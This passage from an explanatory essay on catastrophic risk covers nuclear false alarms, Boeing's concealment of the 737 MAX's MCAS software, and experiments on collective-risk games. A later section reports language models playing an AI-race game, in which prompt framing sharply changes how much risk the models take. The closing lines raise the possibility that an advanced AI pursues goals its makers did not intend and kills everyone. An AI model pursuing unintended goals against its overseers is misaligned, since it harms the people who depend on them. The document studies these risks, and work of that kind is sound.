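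During one of these alarms, William Odom phoned his boss, Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night. By Robert Gates's account, Odom told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president when a third call informed him that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. In a similar incident, officers told Odom that a submarine off the Oregon coast had fired a missile. According to the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder what to do with his last four or five minutes.

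The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

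An officer who sees 1,400 missiles on a quiet night in November should first suspect a computer fault. If there are two serious false alarms per year and the chance of a real surprise attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000, then only about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real, even if the system never misses an attack.

An alarm is much more likely to be real during a crisis. If the chance of a real attack rises to 1% per day while false alarms stay at about 0.55% per day, an alarm has a 65% chance of being real. Using the earlier thresholds, a country with well-protected missiles (90% threshold) would wait and one with vulnerable missiles (40% threshold) would fire. Firing would be rational by the second country's own estimate, but the alarm would be false about a third of the time.

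Checking a second, independent sensor helps a great deal. If that sensor would miss only 1% of real attacks and it shows nothing, the 65% falls to about 2%. Officers recognised the false alarms in 1979 and 1980 this way. However, the check takes time, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine may not leave enough. Sensors can also correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes a night in March when the Soviet Union launched missiles from a site near the Kuril Islands. Officers convened an emergency conference because the area that one of the missiles might hit included Alaska and the tip of Oregon.

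### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make leaders careful, and in 1981 he argued that the world might even be safer if more countries acquired them. Leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win with losses they can bear, and they often miscalculate. But any leader can see that a nuclear war might destroy his own cities. Waltz thought that even a modest chance of retaliation should be enough to deter a leader, because the loss would be so large. Powell's formula implies the same.

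Scott Sagan, who later wrote a book with Waltz in which they debated each other, studied the organisations that handle the weapons. In one of his examples, from the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and triggered the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear missiles. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

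Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are bound to occur in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. He thought the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thought the military learned too little from the false alarms, because it was easier to blame a cheap chip than the design of the whole system. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had already written in 1979 that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

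Brown assured Carter that people would always catch a computer's mistake before anyone did anything irreversible, and the record so far supports him. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy's more recent defense of the system, cites a 1980 Senate report to dispute the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. NORAD had launched fighters the previous November but did not do so in June 1980, which suggests that it had learned something.

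Waltz and Sagan largely addressed different risks. Waltz argued that leaders will choose to run less risk as the potential damage from war grows, while Sagan documented accidents, which don't become rarer because their consequences are worse. The risks are connected because a country that keeps its missiles ready to fire to deter an attack has more ways to fire them by mistake. Waltz was probably right about why Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a way out in 1962, but his argument offers little reassurance about Savitsky, who reportedly thought the war had already begun.

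### What the absence of nuclear war proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two hostile nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear war for 77 years. If the risk of such a war had been 4% per year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be about 4%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high.

We can infer much less about lower risks from the 77 years without nuclear war. At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of going that long without one is 46%, and at 0.1% it is 93%. Someone who initially thought these two annual risks equally likely should now favor the lower one by only two to one. But over the next century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 63% at the higher rate and less than 10% at the lower.

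Counting near misses doesn't settle the question either. If five false alarms had each carried a 10% chance of war, there would still have been a 59% chance of avoiding war. The absence of war might therefore reflect strong safeguards or luck. A sufficiently terrible war would also have left few people to study the record, a problem that also arises when assessing the risks of particle colliders.

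Even a very low risk would not prove that deterrence was the cause. The United States and the Soviet Union had no border dispute of the kind that has started many wars, and their leaders remembered the Second World War. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent all fighting between the countries that own them. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for several days in May 2025. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, said that the conflict challenged the logic of deterrence. Waltz could have replied that the fighting stopped before it became a larger war.

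### Arms control and alert forces in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. But the two countries agreed to reopen a high-level channel between their armed forces, which could help the next time one of them needs to explain an alarm to the other.

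Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to Dave DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated the 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no date for these discussions and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. An analyst told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that China also avoided committing to three-way arms negotiations.

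About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). That is more than half of the 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. Russia and the United States stopped exchanging official data on their forces in 2023, and since New START expired, no treaty obliges them to resume. Outsiders' estimates are therefore becoming less certain, and each government has to rely more on its own intelligence about the other.

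China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes a hasty launch almost impossible. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have deployed up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads. China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, by the Pentagon's count, and is developing an early-warning system. The likely purpose is to ensure that it could retaliate after an attack. But silos and early warning could also allow China to launch on warning, as two other large countries already can, which would add another possible source of a fatal false alarm.

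Critics of the current posture want the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert, so that officers would need hours or days to launch them. This would remove most of the danger from a false alarm when there is no crisis. Opponents worry that during a crisis, a country putting its missiles back on alert might look as if it were preparing to attack. This objection is weaker for a country with plenty of missiles on submarines, because it could retaliate with those and leave its land-based missiles off alert.

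## Boeing's 737 MAX

In 2011, fear of losing customers to a rival led Boeing to put new engines on the 737, an airliner from the 1960s, instead of designing a new one. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had kept out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

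The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). Boeing stood to save far less by cutting corners on the software and pilot training, so the case does not seem like a shrewd gamble.

### The call from American Airlines

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which had new engines and which Airbus said would be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He preferred a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

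That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, to say that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, including 100 planned 737s with new engines. Boeing formally launched that aircraft in August. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

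An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. By March 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as safe, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated the profit at $12–15 million per aircraft, or $43–54 billion if Boeing filled all the orders.

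Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. By July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled, Boeing was advertising the MAX as needing no simulator course. The FAA then approved a computer-based course that took about two hours.

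### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing can lose lift. When the sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again if the reading stayed high after the pilot corrected this. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one failed, the software could force the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

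As with missile warnings, checking one sensor against a second, independent one makes false alarms far rarer. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on 1 flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes 8 million flights a year. With one sensor, MCAS would activate wrongly about 80 times a year. If both sensors had to agree, it would do so about once in 1,250 years. Real sensors can fail together, for example in icy weather, so the true benefit is smaller but still large.

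In March 2016 two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

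Some people at Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the law did not require Boeing to tell them.

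In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf agreed to the description. In 2015, another employee with this authority asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing did not change the design. When Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure".

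### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. MCAS activated on the next flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The following morning, different pilots counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A diver died during the recovery. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing had set the events in motion.

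In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

Fifteen crashes over decades and thousands of aircraft imply a low risk in any one month. If 3,600 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the estimate amounts to one crash per 7,200 aircraft-years. At that rate, 300 or so aircraft flying for five months would have about a 2% chance of a crash. An official might accept that risk while waiting for new software, especially since pilots had been warned. But a MAX had already crashed after the fleet had flown for only about 150 aircraft-years. If the estimate was right, a crash that early had only a 2% chance of happening, which should have made the FAA suspect that the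 danger was greater than estimated.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. Ethiopian investigators identified MCAS and the false sensor data as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance (AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022)). Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had designed MCAS to depend on the pilots' skill and had told pilots almost nothing about it before the first crash.

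### Losing orders now or risking a disaster later

Boeing was certain to lose orders if it waited. A disaster seemed unlikely and years away, and people inside the company disagreed about whether the risk existed. The table treats Boeing as a single actor that would lose $20 billion in a disaster. The last column divides the gain by $20 billion to give the highest added chance of disaster that a purely self-interested company would accept. The $10 million saved by using one sensor is an invented figure.

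| Decision | Gain to Boeing | Highest acceptable added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-engine the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | $7 billion in development costs | 35% |
| Avoid simulator training | Up to $0.4 billion from Southwest alone | 2% |
| Use one sensor instead of two | $10 million | 0.05% |

The first figure would be even higher if it included the orders Boeing kept by acting quickly. A disaster also looks cheaper the further away it is. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year would value a $20 billion loss eight years away at $9.3 billion today, which roughly doubles all three limits.

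Boeing and Airbus were in a race, but not a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides cut safety. Airbus could fit larger engines more easily because the A320 stands higher off the ground, and its better product made caution more expensive for Boeing. If Boeing had waited, many airlines would have bought the A320neo, and their passengers would have been safer. By contrast, if the United States had held back from developing an atomic bomb in 1942, Germany might still have taken the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

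Any cap on Boeing's loss was also far higher than the cap on an insolvent thrift's. American regulators valued a prevented death at roughly $10 million. By that crude measure, the 346 deaths amounted to a loss of about $3.5 billion, and Boeing lost several times as much.

### Misjudgment, other people's money, or habit

These figures suggest that Boeing misjudged the risk. If the FAA's estimate was even roughly right, at least one more crash was close to certain over the fleet's lifetime. A company that knew this would have used both sensors, as Boeing did after the crashes. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said the new software would work only if the sensors agreed, and would activate only once in response to a false reading. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign in 2016, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly,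 or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react.

But a company's losses can differ from those of the people who make its decisions. At Boeing, as at AIG, the rewards came years before the losses. Albaugh retired in 2012, McNerney stepped down as chief executive in 2015, and Teal and Leverkuhn had both left the MAX program before the first crash. Boeing gave Teal a stock award after the MAX's first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule, and gave its technical pilots a prize for their work on the training that needed no simulator. The chief technical pilot, who talked airlines out of simulator training, boasted to a colleague in 2017 that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

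A manager who stood to gain $500,000 by staying on schedule and lose $2 million in a disaster would accept a risk of up to 25%, whereas the company would accept 2% to avoid simulator training. Even executives with a lot of Boeing stock were fairly well protected at first. The share price was $383 shortly before the Lion Air crash and still $355 in December 2019, nine months into the grounding. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, lost his job that month but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

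Pay probably explains the attention to the schedule better than it explains the decision to rely on one sensor. No bonus depended on ignoring the second sensor, and few engineers would knowingly approve an aircraft that was going to crash. However, anything that drew attention to MCAS could have led regulators to ask about training, so even a cheap precaution could have become expensive. In 2013 managers rejected a backup measure of airspeed partly because it might have led to simulator training.

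*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how people come to see a risk as ordinary. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals failed in one of its booster rockets. Seals on earlier flights had come back damaged, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as acceptable, although even 24 safe flights were weak evidence of a low risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that the managers had followed their usual procedures, which had gradually come to allow flights with a dangerous fault, and had not knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives.

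Vaughan's idea of normalization fits the way Boeing copied the test pilot's "catastrophic" result from one document to the next without acting on it, and the company's confidence in the 737 after decades of successful new versions. It fits less well because airlines had no long record of surviving MCAS failures, whereas the shuttle had flown repeatedly with damaged seals. It also doesn't explain why employees in 2013 chose their words to avoid scrutiny. Perhaps they thought extra training was a waste of money and didn't believe that hiding the system put anyone in danger. That seems the most likely explanation, though it requires them to have both concealed the system deliberately and seriously misjudged the risk.

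### The court cases and deterrence

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government by misleading the FAA. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and reformed itself over three years. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 the department offered a new deal with no guilty plea. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The worry was plausible, since a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022.

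O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". Boeing agreed to pay a new fine of $243.6 million and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The families lost their appeal in March 2026, and the court refused in May to rehear it (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

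Boeing settled nearly all of the families' lawsuits in private. Juries awarded $28.45 million to one family in November 2025, $49.5 million to another in May 2026, and $29 million to a third in August, leaving two cases over the Ethiopian crash, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*. The May trial covered only compensation. The court had dismissed claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, but the family's lawyers plan to appeal, KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026) reports. Boeing won the first airline lawsuit over the grounding to go to trial, in which the Polish carrier LOT sought $250 million (Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026)).

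The new fine roughly equals what Boeing would have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training. But a much larger fine might not have prevented the crashes. If managers think the chance of a crash is one in a million, adding $10 billion to the penalty adds only $10,000 to the cost they expect. The prospect of losing $20 billion in business had not made Boeing's managers careful.

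Penalties for withholding information should deter more effectively, because employees know when they are hiding something even if they don't believe it is dangerous. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honesty with the FAA would have led to training that prevented both crashes. To prevent crashes, the penalty has to come before anyone dies and be large enough to matter. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about a quarter of the profit Moody's thought it made on a single MAX, for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

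## Laboratory experiments on shared catastrophe

Nobody outside Boeing can be sure what its managers believed about the 737 MAX. In a laboratory experiment, the players know the odds because the experimenters tell them. If the players still cause a disaster that hurts all of them, neither fraud nor a false belief about the size of the danger explains it, though they may have misjudged one another.

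### A target of 120 euros

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each member of a six-person group. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the condition.

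An equal share of the target is €20. Suppose one player's €20 will decide whether the group reaches the target. Paying leaves the player with €20 for certain, while refusing leaves €40 if the disaster doesn't happen and nothing if it does.

| Chance of losing everything | Player pays | Player refuses (average) | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
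| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The bottom row does not show a failure of cooperation, because at a 10% risk six players who pay nothing keep €216 between them on average, while reaching the target leaves them only €120. At a 50% risk the two amounts are equal. A group that cares only about money has a clear reason to pay only when the risk is 90%, where paying nothing leaves an average of €24. Half of the groups facing that risk still missed the target, most of them narrowly.

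Lack of trust alone doesn't easily explain this. At a 90% risk, a player who pays €20 ends up with €20 if the others contribute enough to reach the target and an average of €2 if they don't, compared with an average of €4 for refusing. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the player thinks the others have more than an 11% chance of contributing enough. But players are also tempted to pay less than €20 and let somebody else cover the gap, as in the game of chicken. If several players wait for someone else to give in, the group can miss the target by a few euros.

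Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that groups that had failed might learn to do better if they played again. Other researchers have since used the same game to study inequality. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% condition and compared it with groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Like *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, it found that poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the burden. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although messages had no effect on committed free riders.

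### Known and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. They then contributed once, all at the same time.

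Suppose nine players give 15 chips each. The tenth can then complete the target by also giving 15, which costs €6, or €5.25 after the €0.05 returned per chip. Refusing would cost €15. But if the other nine give nothing, the tenth cannot reach the target alone and should also give nothing, which makes the game a stag hunt.

In a second version, a spinning wheel later set the loss at between €10 and €20. This uncertainty shouldn't matter, because even a loss of €10 is worse than paying €5.25.

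In a third version, the loss was €15 but the wheel set the threshold at anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The group could be certain of avoiding the loss only by contributing all 200. Everyone would then receive €30, including a guaranteed €20, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. But a player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. The player is €0.80 better off, while the other nine together lose €1.80. The same is true of each of the ten expensive chips, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

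The students behaved much as this arithmetic suggests.

| | Groups that avoided disaster | Average group contribution | Players who gave less than they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known threshold, known loss | 8 of 10 | 151 chips | 2% |
| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 10 of 10 | 156 chips | 2% |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 0 of 10 | 77 chips | 82% |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 chips | 75% |

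Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the disaster. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but all four still suffered it when the wheel was spun. The players understood what the group needed. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and gave 77.

Even when the threshold is known, one player can make the whole group fail. In each of the two groups that failed when both the threshold and the loss were known, a single person gave far less than promised.

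### How much uncertainty is too much

The same arithmetic predicts where cooperation should break down. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/R. A player who expects the others to do their part should contribute that chip only if

15/R ≥ 0.95

which means that R can be at most 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by comparing five ranges, all centered on 150.

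| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that removed all risk | Players who kept their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 condition, the six groups that didn't remove all the risk still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140–160 condition, every group suffered disaster. Uncertainty of about 7% in either direction was therefore enough to make cooperation fail. The change is close to the predicted point, but each condition had only ten groups, so the apparent drop from eight successes to four could be chance. The results for 150 and 100–200 match those from 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, in which case they are not a replication.

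The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If disaster cost each player €95 instead of €15, the limit would rise to 100 chips, and groups could in theory cooperate even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. A worse catastrophe should therefore make restraint easier to sustain, as long as the players' losses are not capped. Neither experiment tested losses above €20.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain. They did worst when they also didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds (Knightian uncertainty). Most real thresholds are uncertain in this way. For example, nobody can put reliable odds on how much fishing a stock will survive.

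Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that fear of a threshold is not enough to make countries cooperate, and that they need another way to turn the problem back into one of coordination. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that stay out, so once enough countries have joined, others gain by joining too, even if nobody knows exactly how much damage the ozone layer can take.

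### A race in which only the winner is at risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a game in which each player creates a danger only for itself, whereas the players in Magdeburg shared a single danger. People recruited online played in pairs as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end.

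The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its small earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

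The table shows a company's average earnings in points if each side makes the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | People's Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
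| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both companies do better if both are reckless, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, both would prefer mutual safety, and the payoffs in the table are those of a stag hunt. But mutual safety is fragile because companies can change their choice between rounds. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a company that plays Unsafe once against a rival that always plays Safe raises its average earnings from 59 to about 99. It wins the whole prize by half a step, and its chance of a setback is only 10%.

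Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. People's appetite for risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The higher rate of Unsafe choices at 10% is hard to interpret because the researchers added that condition later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. Once the researchers accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

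The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it next more than doubled. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the fullest analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but not when they had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the findings don't establish cause and effect.

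Players may also have been confused. They had to pass a comprehension test, but they could take it five times, and players choosing at random would pick Unsafe 50% of the time. The study's model of how strategies spread fits the human results best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies people copy.

In this game, a setback destroys only the earnings of the winner who took the risk, whereas formal models of AI races often include a disaster that harms all the competitors. The game can therefore show how people respond to a reckless rival, but not whether they would endanger others to win.

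### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI language models, with each model playing copies of itself. The team included both researchers from the human experiment, so this is not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. For five of the seven models, the team also reported rates at each level of risk, based on 20 players per level.

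| Unsafe choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, a pattern that was not clear in people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time overall, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate suggests that it also chose Safe when the risk was 60%. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, this is the best policy for two players who are certain to make the same choice, and copies of one model are nearly certain to do so.

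Opus 5 may not have worked this out. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that plays Safe may be weighing the risk, or it may be avoiding an option labeled "unsafe".

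Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who used such a model to make real decisions could therefore largely determine how much risk it took through the prompt. Human players also varied far more than copies of any one model did, so even a model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, is a poor substitute for them.

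### Small stakes and students

None of these experiments involved a real catastrophe. The worst loss in Magdeburg was €20, and the experimenters made sure that nobody lost money overall. The students could also cause several disasters in five practice rounds before the round that counted. The AI race took about 20 minutes, including the instructions, whereas companies and governments have years to build trust, monitor each other and punish cheating.

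Larger stakes would not necessarily change the results. If every amount in the Magdeburg game were a million times larger, the limit on uncertainty would still be 15.8 chips, at least for players who care only about their average payoff. People might well be more cautious with their life savings, but a government that faces a larger loss usually also faces higher prevention costs. The same kind of students played for the same money whether or not they knew the threshold, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the success rates.

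In one respect, the experiments probably overstate how careful people would be elsewhere. The players who caused a disaster bore the losses themselves, unlike the owners of an insolvent thrift, and no bystanders lost anything.

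## How much risk a single AI developer would accept

In the race experiment, a reckless player could lose at most a prize worth £2. The companies building the most capable AI systems may be taking a far larger risk. A system that outperformed people at almost everything might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and some researchers think it could kill everyone. It might also make people much richer and cure most diseases.

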